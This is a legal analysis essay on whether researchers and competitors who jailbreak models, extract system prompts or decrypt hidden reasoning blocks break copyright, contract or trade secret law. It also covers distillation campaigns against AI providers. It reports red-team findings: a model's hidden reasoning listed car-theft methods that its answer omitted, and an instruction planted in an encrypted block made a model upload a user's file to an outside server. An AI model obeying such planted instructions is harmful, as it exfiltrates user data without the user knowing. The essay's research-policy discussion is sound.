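The encryption on a reasoning block raises a separate question under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to fight online piracy, prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A researcher could violate it without entering anyone else's computer. Security researchers have feared this law since 2001, but it probably does not cover most probing of hidden reasoning, because machine-written text is unlikely to be copyrighted.

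### What the law prohibits

The basic rule in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* is that nobody may circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. A measure controls access if, in normal operation, people must supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Passwords and encryption both fit this definition. A lock on a bare list of temperatures is not covered, because copyright does not protect the list. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the lock, without the owner's authority.

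The owner can bring a claim without showing that anyone infringed the copyright, according to the treatise chapter *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. Fair use, which lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and research, is therefore not a direct defense. Judge Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, gives the example of a filmmaker who gets around a lock to use a news clip. Using the clip might be fair use, but breaking the lock might still be illegal.

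The law separately bans making, selling or offering to the public any tool that is designed mainly to circumvent access controls, has little commercial use other than circumvention, or is marketed for that purpose.

A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. A violation is a crime only if it is willful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so an academic faces less risk of prosecution under this law than under the CFAA.

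### Felten and Sklyarov

In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove the watermarks (hidden identifying signals) that it planned to put in digital music. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded. The researchers turned down the prize money, which required confidentiality, and planned to present a paper in April 2001. The recording industry warned them by letter that publishing could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper. They presented it that August, after they had sued and the industry had said it would not take them to court.

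In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas, where he had just spoken at a hacker convention about weaknesses in e-book protection. He had written a program for his employer, ElcomSoft, that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. He spent three weeks in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him in exchange for his testimony, and a jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002.

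Neither man lost in court, but researchers had seen one colleague withdraw a paper and another go to jail. Felten's case is closer to research on hidden reasoning, because the threat concerned a paper about a weakness rather than a product for sale.

### Whether infringement has to be in view

Companies soon used the law against their competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes how makers of durable goods brought lawsuits that critics saw as attempts to shut out competition.

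Chamberlain made garage door openers that ran on copyrighted software, and it sued Skylink for selling a universal remote that worked with them. In 2004 the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. It held that the law covers only circumvention with a "reasonable relationship" to a right that copyright protects, and customers do not infringe copyright by opening their own garages.

The same year, the Sixth Circuit ruled against Lexmark, whose printers used an electronic handshake to reject other companies' toner cartridges. The court found that the handshake did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

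The Ninth Circuit took a stricter view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users and evaded Blizzard's bot detector. The court held that section 1201 gives copyright owners a separate right to control access, whether or not the circumvention is linked to infringement. It also found that the detector controlled access to the live game world that Blizzard's servers helped to generate, but not to the game code, which players could already read on their own computers.

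According to Pillard, no other appeals court has adopted the Federal Circuit's narrower reading. Researchers should expect to face the Ninth Circuit's stricter reading, which applies in California. Even under that reading, the lock must protect a copyrighted work.

### Exceptions that did not fit

Congress wrote exceptions into section 1201 for several kinds of research. The reverse engineering exception lets someone who lawfully has a program bypass its lock to make another program work with it. That exception is little use to someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer.

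The exception for encryption research covers people who look for flaws in the encryption of copyrighted works. They must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand. A court also considers whether they have training or a job in the field, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. These factors would favor a cryptographer like Green. But a researcher who is interested in the model's reasoning, rather than how the company encrypted it, probably isn't doing encryption research.

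The exception for security testing requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, so it does not cover testing that a company has refused to allow. Neither this exception nor the one for encryption research covers work that breaks another law, so when it is unclear whether research violates the CFAA, it is also unclear whether either exception applies. Green considered the security testing exception "both overly narrow and vague" and said fear of liability had led him to leave some devices alone.

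### Green's exemption and his lawsuit

The law also allows temporary exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office reviews requests for them, and the Librarian of Congress adopts those recommended by the head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights. Under the standard in the Federal Register (2024), the evidence must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

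Green asked for a security research exemption in the 2015 round. The Librarian granted one for consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, but the research had to take place in a controlled environment, and most of the exemption took effect a year late. Green thought the exemption was too narrow, and in 2016 he and the inventor Andrew Huang sued. The 2018 round dropped the controlled environment requirement and the limits on device types, which gave Green what he had asked for.

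The exemption still required that the research break no other law. According to NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, the Register agreed with the Justice Department in 2021 that this condition could make researchers heavily liable under section 1201 because of a minor violation of an unrelated law. The 2021 exemption replaced the condition with a warning that other laws still apply. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

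Green's lawsuit achieved less. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to block the law while the case continued. The Free State Foundation (2022), a think tank that supports section 1201, reported that the government had conceded that Green's plans, which included an academic book on getting past access controls, would not violate the law. In August 2024 the court rejected his remaining argument, that the law restricts so much free speech that it cannot be enforced against anyone. Judge Pillard wrote that the law regulates the act of breaking a lock, not speech, and that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work. A researcher could still argue that applying the law to their own project is unconstitutional, but Green had dropped that claim.

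Green therefore got his protection from the rulemaking, not the Constitution, and it expires unless the Librarian renews it every three years. The exemption also has limits that matter for AI. It covers only computer programs, and the researcher must meet its definition of good faith and work on either a lawfully acquired device or a system whose owner or operator has authorized the work.

### The request to exempt AI research

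In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. His supporters broadened this to "AI trustworthiness research", which would cover discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The supporters included HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs; the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group; and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research. The opponents were an app developers' association; groups from the film, music, game and news industries; and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried about disc players with AI in them. No major AI provider filed an objection in its own name.

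The Register recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian agreed. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives reasons that are mostly good news for researchers, because the Register found that most of the testing they described was not circumvention in the first place:

- *New accounts.* A researcher who opens another account after a ban is using valid credentials, even if the provider's terms forbid it. Most district courts that have considered valid passwords in the wrong hands have found no circumvention. Hacking the login system itself could be different.
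- *Rate limits.* These limit how often someone can send requests. They do not require any information or process to reach a work, and a program that waits before trying again is complying with the limit.
- *Jailbreak prompts.* A model's safety training and filters let through an almost endless variety of prompts, so they do not control access. The system also processes a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt.

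The Register also thought the researchers' real problem was that companies could close their accounts, which an exemption would not solve. One study had left Baidu's chatbot out of its main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. In another, the company behind the image generator Midjourney banned an artist, who opened two more accounts and finished the project. Neither example showed that anyone had given up research because of section 1201. The Register argued that an exemption might even do harm by implying that the same conduct was illegal without one.

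NTIA supported the exemption, though it agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. They disagreed about jailbreaks that trick a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider gives it. NTIA would treat these as circumvention because the model's training is meant to keep the instructions secret. The Register replied that jailbreaks as the researchers had described them were unlikely to count as circumvention. This disagreement is the part of the 2024 proceeding closest to the asking case.

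The Register's findings are useful, but they do not bind courts, and they depend on evidence that she called thin in places. Supporters gave that evidence before OpenAI released o1, so it did not cover encrypted reasoning. In a commentary, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the findings on prompts, accounts and rate limits, but warned that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research with no security purpose. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the commentary, had argued for the exemption at the hearing.

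The next round has begun, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which she will reconsider. The security research exemption should therefore continue until 2030. Supporters of an AI exemption would have needed to file a new petition by August 24, since there is none to renew. The Office has sorted the new requests and the disputed repair exemption into ten classes, but its page on the proceeding does not list them or mention AI. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7.

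### Whether anyone owns a model's reasoning

The law on breaking digital locks applies only when the lock protects a copyrighted work, and American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* summarizes the court's holding that a work created entirely by an autonomous AI system cannot have a copyright. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2 but could still take up the question in a later case.

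Hidden reasoning looks like a clear example of such a work. The model generates every word, nobody at the company edits the text, and usually nobody reads it. *The Copyright Office First Two AI Reports* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled on a book whose words supposedly came from "non-human spiritual beings". The court held that the book could have a copyright only if people had selected and arranged the revelations. A provider would struggle to show even that much human involvement in hidden reasoning. A company has a weaker claim to authorship when it shapes the text less, and OpenAI wanted o1 to write its reasoning unaltered.

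The court in Thaler's case also wrote that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Denies Artificial Intelligence Authorship Claim for Artwork Copyright*. A provider could cite this passage because its engineers created the model, but the court was explaining that people who use AI can still be authors. It did not hold that whoever builds a model is the author of everything it writes. No court has settled how much human input is enough for authorship. Ankit Sahni, who made an image by giving an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset, sued the Copyright Office in May over its refusal to register the image, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026).

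The provider's better argument is that reasoning can contain text written by people. A model may repeat parts of the user's question, a web page it has read, or its system prompt. A long enough passage could be under copyright even if the reasoning around it is not. Users would normally own the copyright in their own words and could authorize decrypting them. Of the three, the system prompt is the most likely to belong to the provider.

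### Whether the lock also guards software

A provider could also argue that its locks protect the software that runs the model, which was at least partly written by people. This argument is good for the login page but much weaker for the encryption on a reasoning block, because decrypting a block reveals only text, not code. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office left open whether a model itself can be copyrighted, and doubted that customers ever access the model, since other programs may run between them and it.

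A provider could use *MDY v. Blizzard* to make a more ambitious version of this argument. If Blizzard could have rights in a live game world as well as in its code, the provider might claim similar rights in a model as it runs. But people drew the landscapes and composed the sounds that players experienced in the game. Nobody at the provider writes the reasoning a model produces in response to a customer's question, so a court would probably reject the comparison.

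### The four cases

A subscriber can safely ask a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. The U.S. Copyright Office does not regard prompting as circumvention, even when the prompt is a jailbreak, and the reasoning probably has no copyright because a model wrote it. Asking for the system prompt is a little riskier. People wrote it, so it may be copyrighted, and NTIA thinks a jailbreak could count as circumvention.

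When researchers probe their own blocks, measuring a block's length or the model's response time decrypts nothing. When Green sent a block back, the provider's server decrypted it. That resembles using a valid password in a way the owner did not intend, which most district courts do not treat as circumvention. Extracting the text is less certain, because a court might see it as indirectly decrypting the block without the provider's authority. The researcher's best defense would then be that the text has no copyright. The security research exemption would not help, because it covers computer programs and the reasoning is text. Publishing working extraction code would raise the same question under the ban on circumvention tools, and the rulemaking cannot grant exemptions from that ban.

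The public-log case is riskier because the reasoning may repeat code or documents by strangers who gave the team no authority. The minimum damages would be about $63 million if a court found a copyrighted passage in each of the 315,320 blocks and counted each as a separate act, but that is very unlikely. A court must also waive damages for a nonprofit university that can show it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

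Most of the August team worked in Germany, where European rules apply. The EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member countries to prohibit circumvention of measures that restrict acts a copyright holder has the right to forbid. This is closer to the Federal Circuit's reading than to the Ninth Circuit's. The directive's preamble says the protection should not hinder research into cryptography. EU copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, so a model's reasoning would probably fall outside it.

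Competitors benefit from these limits on section 1201 as much as researchers do. If reasoning has no copyright, copying it in bulk to train a rival model does not violate the section. If OpenAI is right that the suspected distillers manipulated its models without breaking the encryption, the Register's view of jailbreak prompts would also favor them. A competitor's commercial motive would expose it to criminal charges only if it had circumvented a lock on a copyrighted work. A provider that wants to stop distillation would do better to rely on its contracts or on trade secret law.

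## What the terms of service forbid

A provider that cannot use copyright law against someone who probes hidden reasoning can still enforce its terms of service. Every account holder accepts these terms, which can forbid conduct that no statute prohibits. The large providers all ban bypassing their safeguards. Extracting hidden reasoning probably breaks that ban, although the clauses don't mention reasoning. A court would probably award only small damages for such a breach, but the provider can close the researcher's account without going to court.

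### The clauses side by side

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, took effect on January 1. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect in October 2025 and also bind users to its *Usage Policy*, whose latest version took effect on November 12, 2026. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms of service has clauses on the same four subjects.

| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (October 2025 and November 2026) | Google (May 2024) |
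| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse engineering | No attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components", except where the law protects them | No attempts to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" the service, with the same exception | No reverse engineering to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, unless the law allows it |
| Bypassing safeguards | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Users may not "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without prior authorization | No jailbreaking or prompt injection outside Google's own testing programs |
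| Extracting data | Users may not "programmatically extract data or Output" | Users may not "crawl, scrape, or otherwise harvest data" except as the terms permit | No automated access that ignores the machine-readable instructions on Google's pages |
| Training on outputs | No using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No using outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization | No using AI-generated content to develop machine learning models |

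xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bans using its outputs to develop competing models or services. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 tells users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belong to an official red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) or have the company's approval.

The training clauses affect safety research differently. Suppose a university lab recovers some hidden reasoning and uses it to train a small program that flags deception. Anthropic's policy forbids this without permission, while OpenAI's terms forbid it only if the program competes with OpenAI.

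Most serious probing uses the API, which lets software send requests to a model, and API customers sign a different agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI defined reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and banned extracting data except as the service permits. It also let customers train classifiers on output if they kept the classifiers to themselves. A newer version took effect on January 1, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

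OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add that customers may use the API only as its documentation describes. Read literally, this forbids any experiment that the documentation doesn't describe, including a good deal of security research.

### Whether the ban covers hidden reasoning

None of these OpenAI and Anthropic documents names hidden reasoning, chains of thought or encrypted blocks, and Google's May 2024 terms predate o1. A provider that objected to probing would therefore have to rely on a general clause.

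The bypass clauses fit best, because encryption is a protective measure in any ordinary sense. OpenAI used similar language in 2024 when it warned o1 users about circumventing safeguards. The reverse engineering clauses fit less well, because OpenAI's clause is about the service's components, whereas reasoning is something a model produces.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned bypassing restrictions only "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", so someone who jailbroke Claude to read its reasoning about a math problem could have argued that nothing harmful came out. That argument no longer works, because the current policy gives harmful output as just one example of what the ban covers. The change probably matters most to API customers, since the October 2025 consumer terms already banned bypassing "any of our systems or protective measures".

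A researcher's best reply is that the reasoning counts as output, so they decrypted something that already belonged to them. OpenAI assigns users all its rights in their output, which it defines as what they receive from the service based on their input. An API customer receives the encrypted block, and OpenAI bills the tokens in it as output.

OpenAI could answer that customers receive only the locked copy, and that owning the reasoning doesn't entitle them to bypass a safeguard on OpenAI's servers. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to deny that reasoning is output, because its ban on training competing models applies only to output and so wouldn't cover reasoning. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by assigning outputs "subject to your compliance" with its terms, so a user who breaks those terms to get the reasoning may never own it.

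### How far Anthropic's research exception reaches

Anthropic's current policy has an exception for security research, but it does not apply to the ban on bypassing guardrails. The exception is in the section on compromising computer systems, and its opening words, "This section does not prohibit", limit it to that section. It covers work on systems the researcher owns or operates, work the system's owner has authorized, and work within the scope of a bug bounty program or disclosure policy. The bypass ban is in a separate section on platform abuse, which allows bypassing only with "prior authorization from Anthropic".

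So a researcher may use Claude to attack their own server, but needs permission before attacking Claude's guardrails. Promptly reporting a flaw found without permission does not undo the breach, though it may persuade Anthropic to overlook it.

Someone working under Anthropic's bug bounty program could argue that the program itself is prior authorization. That argument is sensible where the program's scope clearly includes hidden reasoning. It would have been a weak defense for Green, because Anthropic did not regard Green's findings as a security problem, and a program for finding security flaws does not obviously authorize work that finds something else.

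### What the terms mean for other researchers

The same clauses affect academics who have no interest in hidden reasoning. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The researchers listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and added any that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They then sorted the clauses into 15 categories and considered what each would mean for research.

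All five companies ban abuse of their platforms, and these bans often cover breaching guardrails. Only three other categories appear in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, child safety, and violence or hatred. Anthropic has clauses in every category, partly because Davidson and colleagues took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. The number of categories also does not measure strictness, since one broad sentence can forbid more than a page of examples.

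Most of Davidson and colleagues' worries concern social science. Anthropic forbids building systems that infer people's emotions, with exceptions for medicine and safety but none for psychologists. OpenAI requires its own review before anyone uses its models for national security purposes, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting that review. Google spreads its rules over separate terms for Gemini's API, its APIs in general and generative AI, so researchers may struggle to work out which rules apply.

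They conclude that independent research into how easily guardrails fail "would be prohibited despite its importance". This is a little too strong, because Anthropic, Google and xAI all allow such work with permission or inside their own programs. But research that needs a company's permission is a poor substitute for testing that company independently.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. The addendum would suit a university team with an ethics board better than a weekend project like Green's. The study did not include interviews with researchers, so it shows what the terms prohibit but not whether anyone has changed a project because of them.

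### What a breach can cost

The usual penalty is losing access. Anthropic may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" even if it only suspects a violation, though it says that triggering an automatic block is not by itself evidence of one. OpenAI may suspend an account once it determines that the user broke the terms, and the user can appeal to its support team. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require it to decide "reasonably and objectively" and let consumers sue in their local courts.

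Elsewhere, a ChatGPT user who wants to fight a suspension must first try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days. The dispute then goes to private arbitration, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account or can use a small claims court. Either OpenAI or the user can skip these steps and ask an ordinary court for an injunction, meaning an order to stop, against "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", but this exception is probably of little use to a suspended researcher.

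Damages are the less likely penalty, and the contracts differ on them:

- The May 2025 version of OpenAI's API agreement generally excluded claims for lost profits and other indirect losses, but not when a customer had broken the rules on bypassing or reverse engineering.
- The same agreement capped a customer's total liability at what they had paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months. A lab that had spent $2,000 would owe at most $2,000. The cap did not apply to "willful misconduct", however, and OpenAI could argue that nobody bypasses encryption by accident.
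- Anthropic's consumer terms make users cover its losses, including reasonable legal fees, from any "breach or alleged breach". An individual could in theory owe money over an accusation that Anthropic never proved, though a court might well refuse to enforce that.

### When courts enforce such clauses

American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button. They are more skeptical of terms that a website links to at the bottom of a page. Providers require people to accept the terms when opening an account, so a researcher would have trouble denying that there was a contract.

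The leading case on reverse engineering bans is *Bowers v. Baystate*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2003. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a license that prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, bought copies, took the product apart and released its own version. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract. Baystate argued that copyright law allows reverse engineering as fair use and that a contract could not prohibit it. The court upheld the award, reasoning that people may agree by contract not to do things that copyright law would otherwise allow.

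Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point because he thought a license nobody could negotiate was in effect a private law abolishing fair use. The Fifth Circuit had taken a similar view in 1988, when it refused to apply a Louisiana statute that let software companies ban reverse engineering in their licenses. Neither court's ruling binds judges in California, whose law governs OpenAI's consumer terms for most of the world.

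A more recent ruling from San Francisco helps researchers. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from X. He held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts its users owned, because this would amount to a private copyright system. OpenAI also tells its customers that they own their output, so the same objection might apply to its terms. But hidden reasoning, unlike the posts on X, is not public.

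The exceptions for whatever "applicable law" protects matter mostly in Europe. The EU's software directive lets lawful users of a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and it voids contract terms to the contrary. The directive may not help AI customers, because they send requests to a program on the provider's servers and never get a copy. The United States has no general statute that protects reverse engineering from contract restrictions. A law that overrides contracts does so even when the contract includes no exception for it, so researchers lose little from the exception's absence in the Anthropic API terms that ConductAtlas quotes.

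### How platforms have used their terms

Social media companies have tried both main remedies, suspension and a lawsuit, against people who studied them. Suspension worked better.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop because its terms prohibited automated collection. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut them off from Facebook data they were using in other projects.

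Facebook defended the suspensions partly by pointing to a privacy order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had imposed on it. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook also had an argument about consent, since the volunteers could not consent for the people whose ads they copied. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers who had paid to reach the public. No court ever considered either argument, because Facebook did not need to sue to impose the suspensions.

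X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports accusing the company of tolerating hate speech. For one of those reports, the Center had collected posts with an automated tool. X claimed that this breached its ban on scraping and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, applying a California law against lawsuits that punish speech, and X appealed. Breyer had found that the advertisers left because of what the Center published, so X could not recover those losses as damages for the scraping.

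An AI company that sued over an embarrassing paper would face the same problem. If customers left because they had read what a model was thinking, the company's loss would come from the publication rather than the bypassing. But Breyer did not hold that bans on scraping are unenforceable. A provider that asked only for an injunction, or for the cost of repairing a flaw, would have a better case than X did. It could also close the account, as Facebook did.

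### Contract law and the four cases

Simply asking a model for its hidden reasoning probably doesn't breach the terms, because a user who accepts a refusal hasn't bypassed anything. Using a jailbreak to get it breaches Anthropic's and Google's terms, which both ban jailbreaking by name, and probably OpenAI's too. The jailbreak probably doesn't break any statute. The provider would struggle to show any loss from it, so the subscriber risks losing their account but very little money.

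In the own-block case, whether a researcher breaks the terms depends on the experiment and on whether it uses the API or a chat product. Measuring the length of reasoning uses numbers that OpenAI reports. Running dozens of trials by script is normal on the API, but both companies' consumer terms restrict automated use of their chat products. Sending a block from a second account, as Green did, is harder to defend under OpenAI's current rule that customers follow the documentation. Extracting the text probably breaches the bypass clauses, and the researcher's main defense is the claim to own the output.

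That defense fails in the public-log case. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. Customers also had to promise that they held all the rights and permissions needed for whatever they sent to the model, and the August team had no permission from the strangers whose blocks it collected. Anthropic's current policy also forbids using its products to gain access to private information without permission. The team probably breached several clauses, and nothing in the contracts required leniency for telling the providers first.

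Contract law treats the competitor more harshly than the researchers, which neither the CFAA nor section 1201 reliably does. The competitor breaches the training clauses as well as the bypass clauses, and its position is close to Baystate's, since both studied a rival's product in order to replace it. The provider can also point to lost sales caused directly by the breach. But a contract binds only those who accepted it. If the competitor buys the reasoning from whoever extracted it, and did not encourage the extraction, the provider needs a right that it can enforce without a contract.

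## What providers have to protect

Trade secret law is the most likely source of such a right, because it can apply to people who never accepted a provider's terms. Whether hidden reasoning deserves that protection depends on what a provider loses when someone else reads it. Providers worry about copying, misuse and losing a way to monitor their models. Copying is by far the best documented of these concerns.

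### Copying

The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

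Two of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This would have produced plausible explanations rather than copies of the hidden reasoning, but such explanations can still be good training data. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning, though Anthropic does not say whether Moonshot succeeded.

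Anthropic accused Alibaba of a later, larger campaign that used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

An experiment cited by Panfilov and colleagues suggests why a rival would want a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Researchers trained a small open-weight model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after learning from answers alone, and 76.0% when the researchers added reasoning they had reconstructed from the answers and summaries.

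OpenAI ran the other experiment and reported it on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained two copies of the same base model, one on exact reasoning and the other on summaries and final answers. The first copy generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

The mathematics result weakens the providers' case for secrecy, because the copiers gained 7.6 points without seeing any hidden reasoning. Secrecy evidently makes copying less effective but doesn't stop it. OpenAI's test is better evidence for secrecy, because it compares the exact text of the hidden reasoning with what customers can already get.

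The providers also say copying is a safety problem. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a rival's model could help with cyberattacks without having been trained to refuse. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that distillation lets Chinese developers secure American advances just as AI may start to speed up AI research.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to a model's performance, since DeepSeek's models are among China's best even though it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models too (Defense One, 2026), so Anthropic's count may cover only part of what DeepSeek collected.

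### Dangerous detail in the reasoning

Developers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers but are wary of training the reasoning in the same way. A model's hidden reasoning may therefore contain harmful information that its answer leaves out.

In a test, Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning named makes and model years and listed several ways to steal the cars.

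This was a proof of concept, and much of what the model wrote about car theft was already well known. The same gap would be far more serious if the question were about a pathogen. But a safe harbor would make little difference to someone planning a crime, who already risks more serious consequences than a suspended account. For researchers, the danger is mostly in what they publish, and they can describe a dangerous passage without printing it.

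Secrecy can also help an attacker. In another of the team's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol received an encrypted block containing a planted instruction. It wrote a script that edited a presentation as the user had asked but also uploaded the file to an outside server. The instruction did not appear in the visible transcript. Providers have good reason to check where a block comes from, but a user who could read the block might have spotted the instruction.

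### Keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring

OpenAI originally justified hiding o1's reasoning by saying it wanted to monitor text it had not trained to please anyone. If a law required every provider to show raw reasoning to its customers, some customers would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and providers would have a commercial reason to train those passages away. That training would make the reasoning worse evidence of what the model was doing.

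A safe harbor would not show customers a model's raw reasoning, but a researcher who published an embarrassing passage could put some of the same pressure on the provider to train the reasoning. The damage would come from that training, which the provider could decide not to do.

Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so customers who cannot read it may let a bad process run longer.

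### Whether hidden reasoning is a trade secret

Under American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, says a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) easily qualify.

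The owner can sue people who acquire the secret by improper means. It can also sue people who got the secret from someone else and knew, or had reason to know, that it had been improperly obtained. That could include a company that buys extracted reasoning.

Ordinary answers fit this law poorly because they are hardly secret. As Sokhansanj points out, anyone with an account can get them. According to the commentary, the case would be different if distillers could obtain "full nonpublic reasoning chains", but "there's no evidence that's happening".

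That was in July, before the August disclosure by Panfilov and colleagues and the extraction campaign that OpenAI reported in September. Sokhansanj's point about ordinary answers still holds, but the exception is no longer hypothetical, and it covers Panfilov's team as well as the suspected distillers.

A provider would still have to show that its secrecy measures were reasonable. Encryption, trained refusals and contract terms help, and the law does not demand perfect secrecy. But a defendant could point out that encrypted blocks still worked in other people's accounts after Green's warning, and Anthropic's reply to him would be embarrassing in court. The later fixes make this defense much weaker for reasoning produced since. Anthropic could not claim secrecy for the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its users in full.

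The provider must also show that the secret has value, and one trace of a model doing long division is worth almost nothing to a rival. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a guide for software developers, treats the model's learned behavior as the secret and its outputs as the means of extracting it. On that theory, only someone who collects a great deal of reasoning takes anything valuable. To sue a researcher over a few traces, a provider would have to argue that the text itself was a secret. That argument is plausible if the text reveals how the company trains its models, but weak for most other reasoning.

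### Improper means and reverse engineering

The main federal trade secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. The definition excludes reverse engineering, so people who buy a product may take it apart and use what they learn. A researcher would say sending requests to a model and studying the responses is also reverse engineering.

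Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service defeats the reverse engineering defense. Legal Layer's guide argues that knowingly breaching a ban on distillation does defeat it, because an API customer never owns the product and may use it only under conditions. The guide also gives the main objection, that Congress chose to protect reverse engineering and a private contract should not be able to undo that choice.

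The objection seems right, at least for researchers. Promising not to bypass a safeguard is different from promising to keep a secret, and someone who has never seen the reasoning has no secret to keep. A researcher who does not train a model has not broken a ban on distillation. Legal Layer falls back on the narrower claim that a breach is strong evidence against the defense, and accepts that a court might treat the matter as purely contractual.

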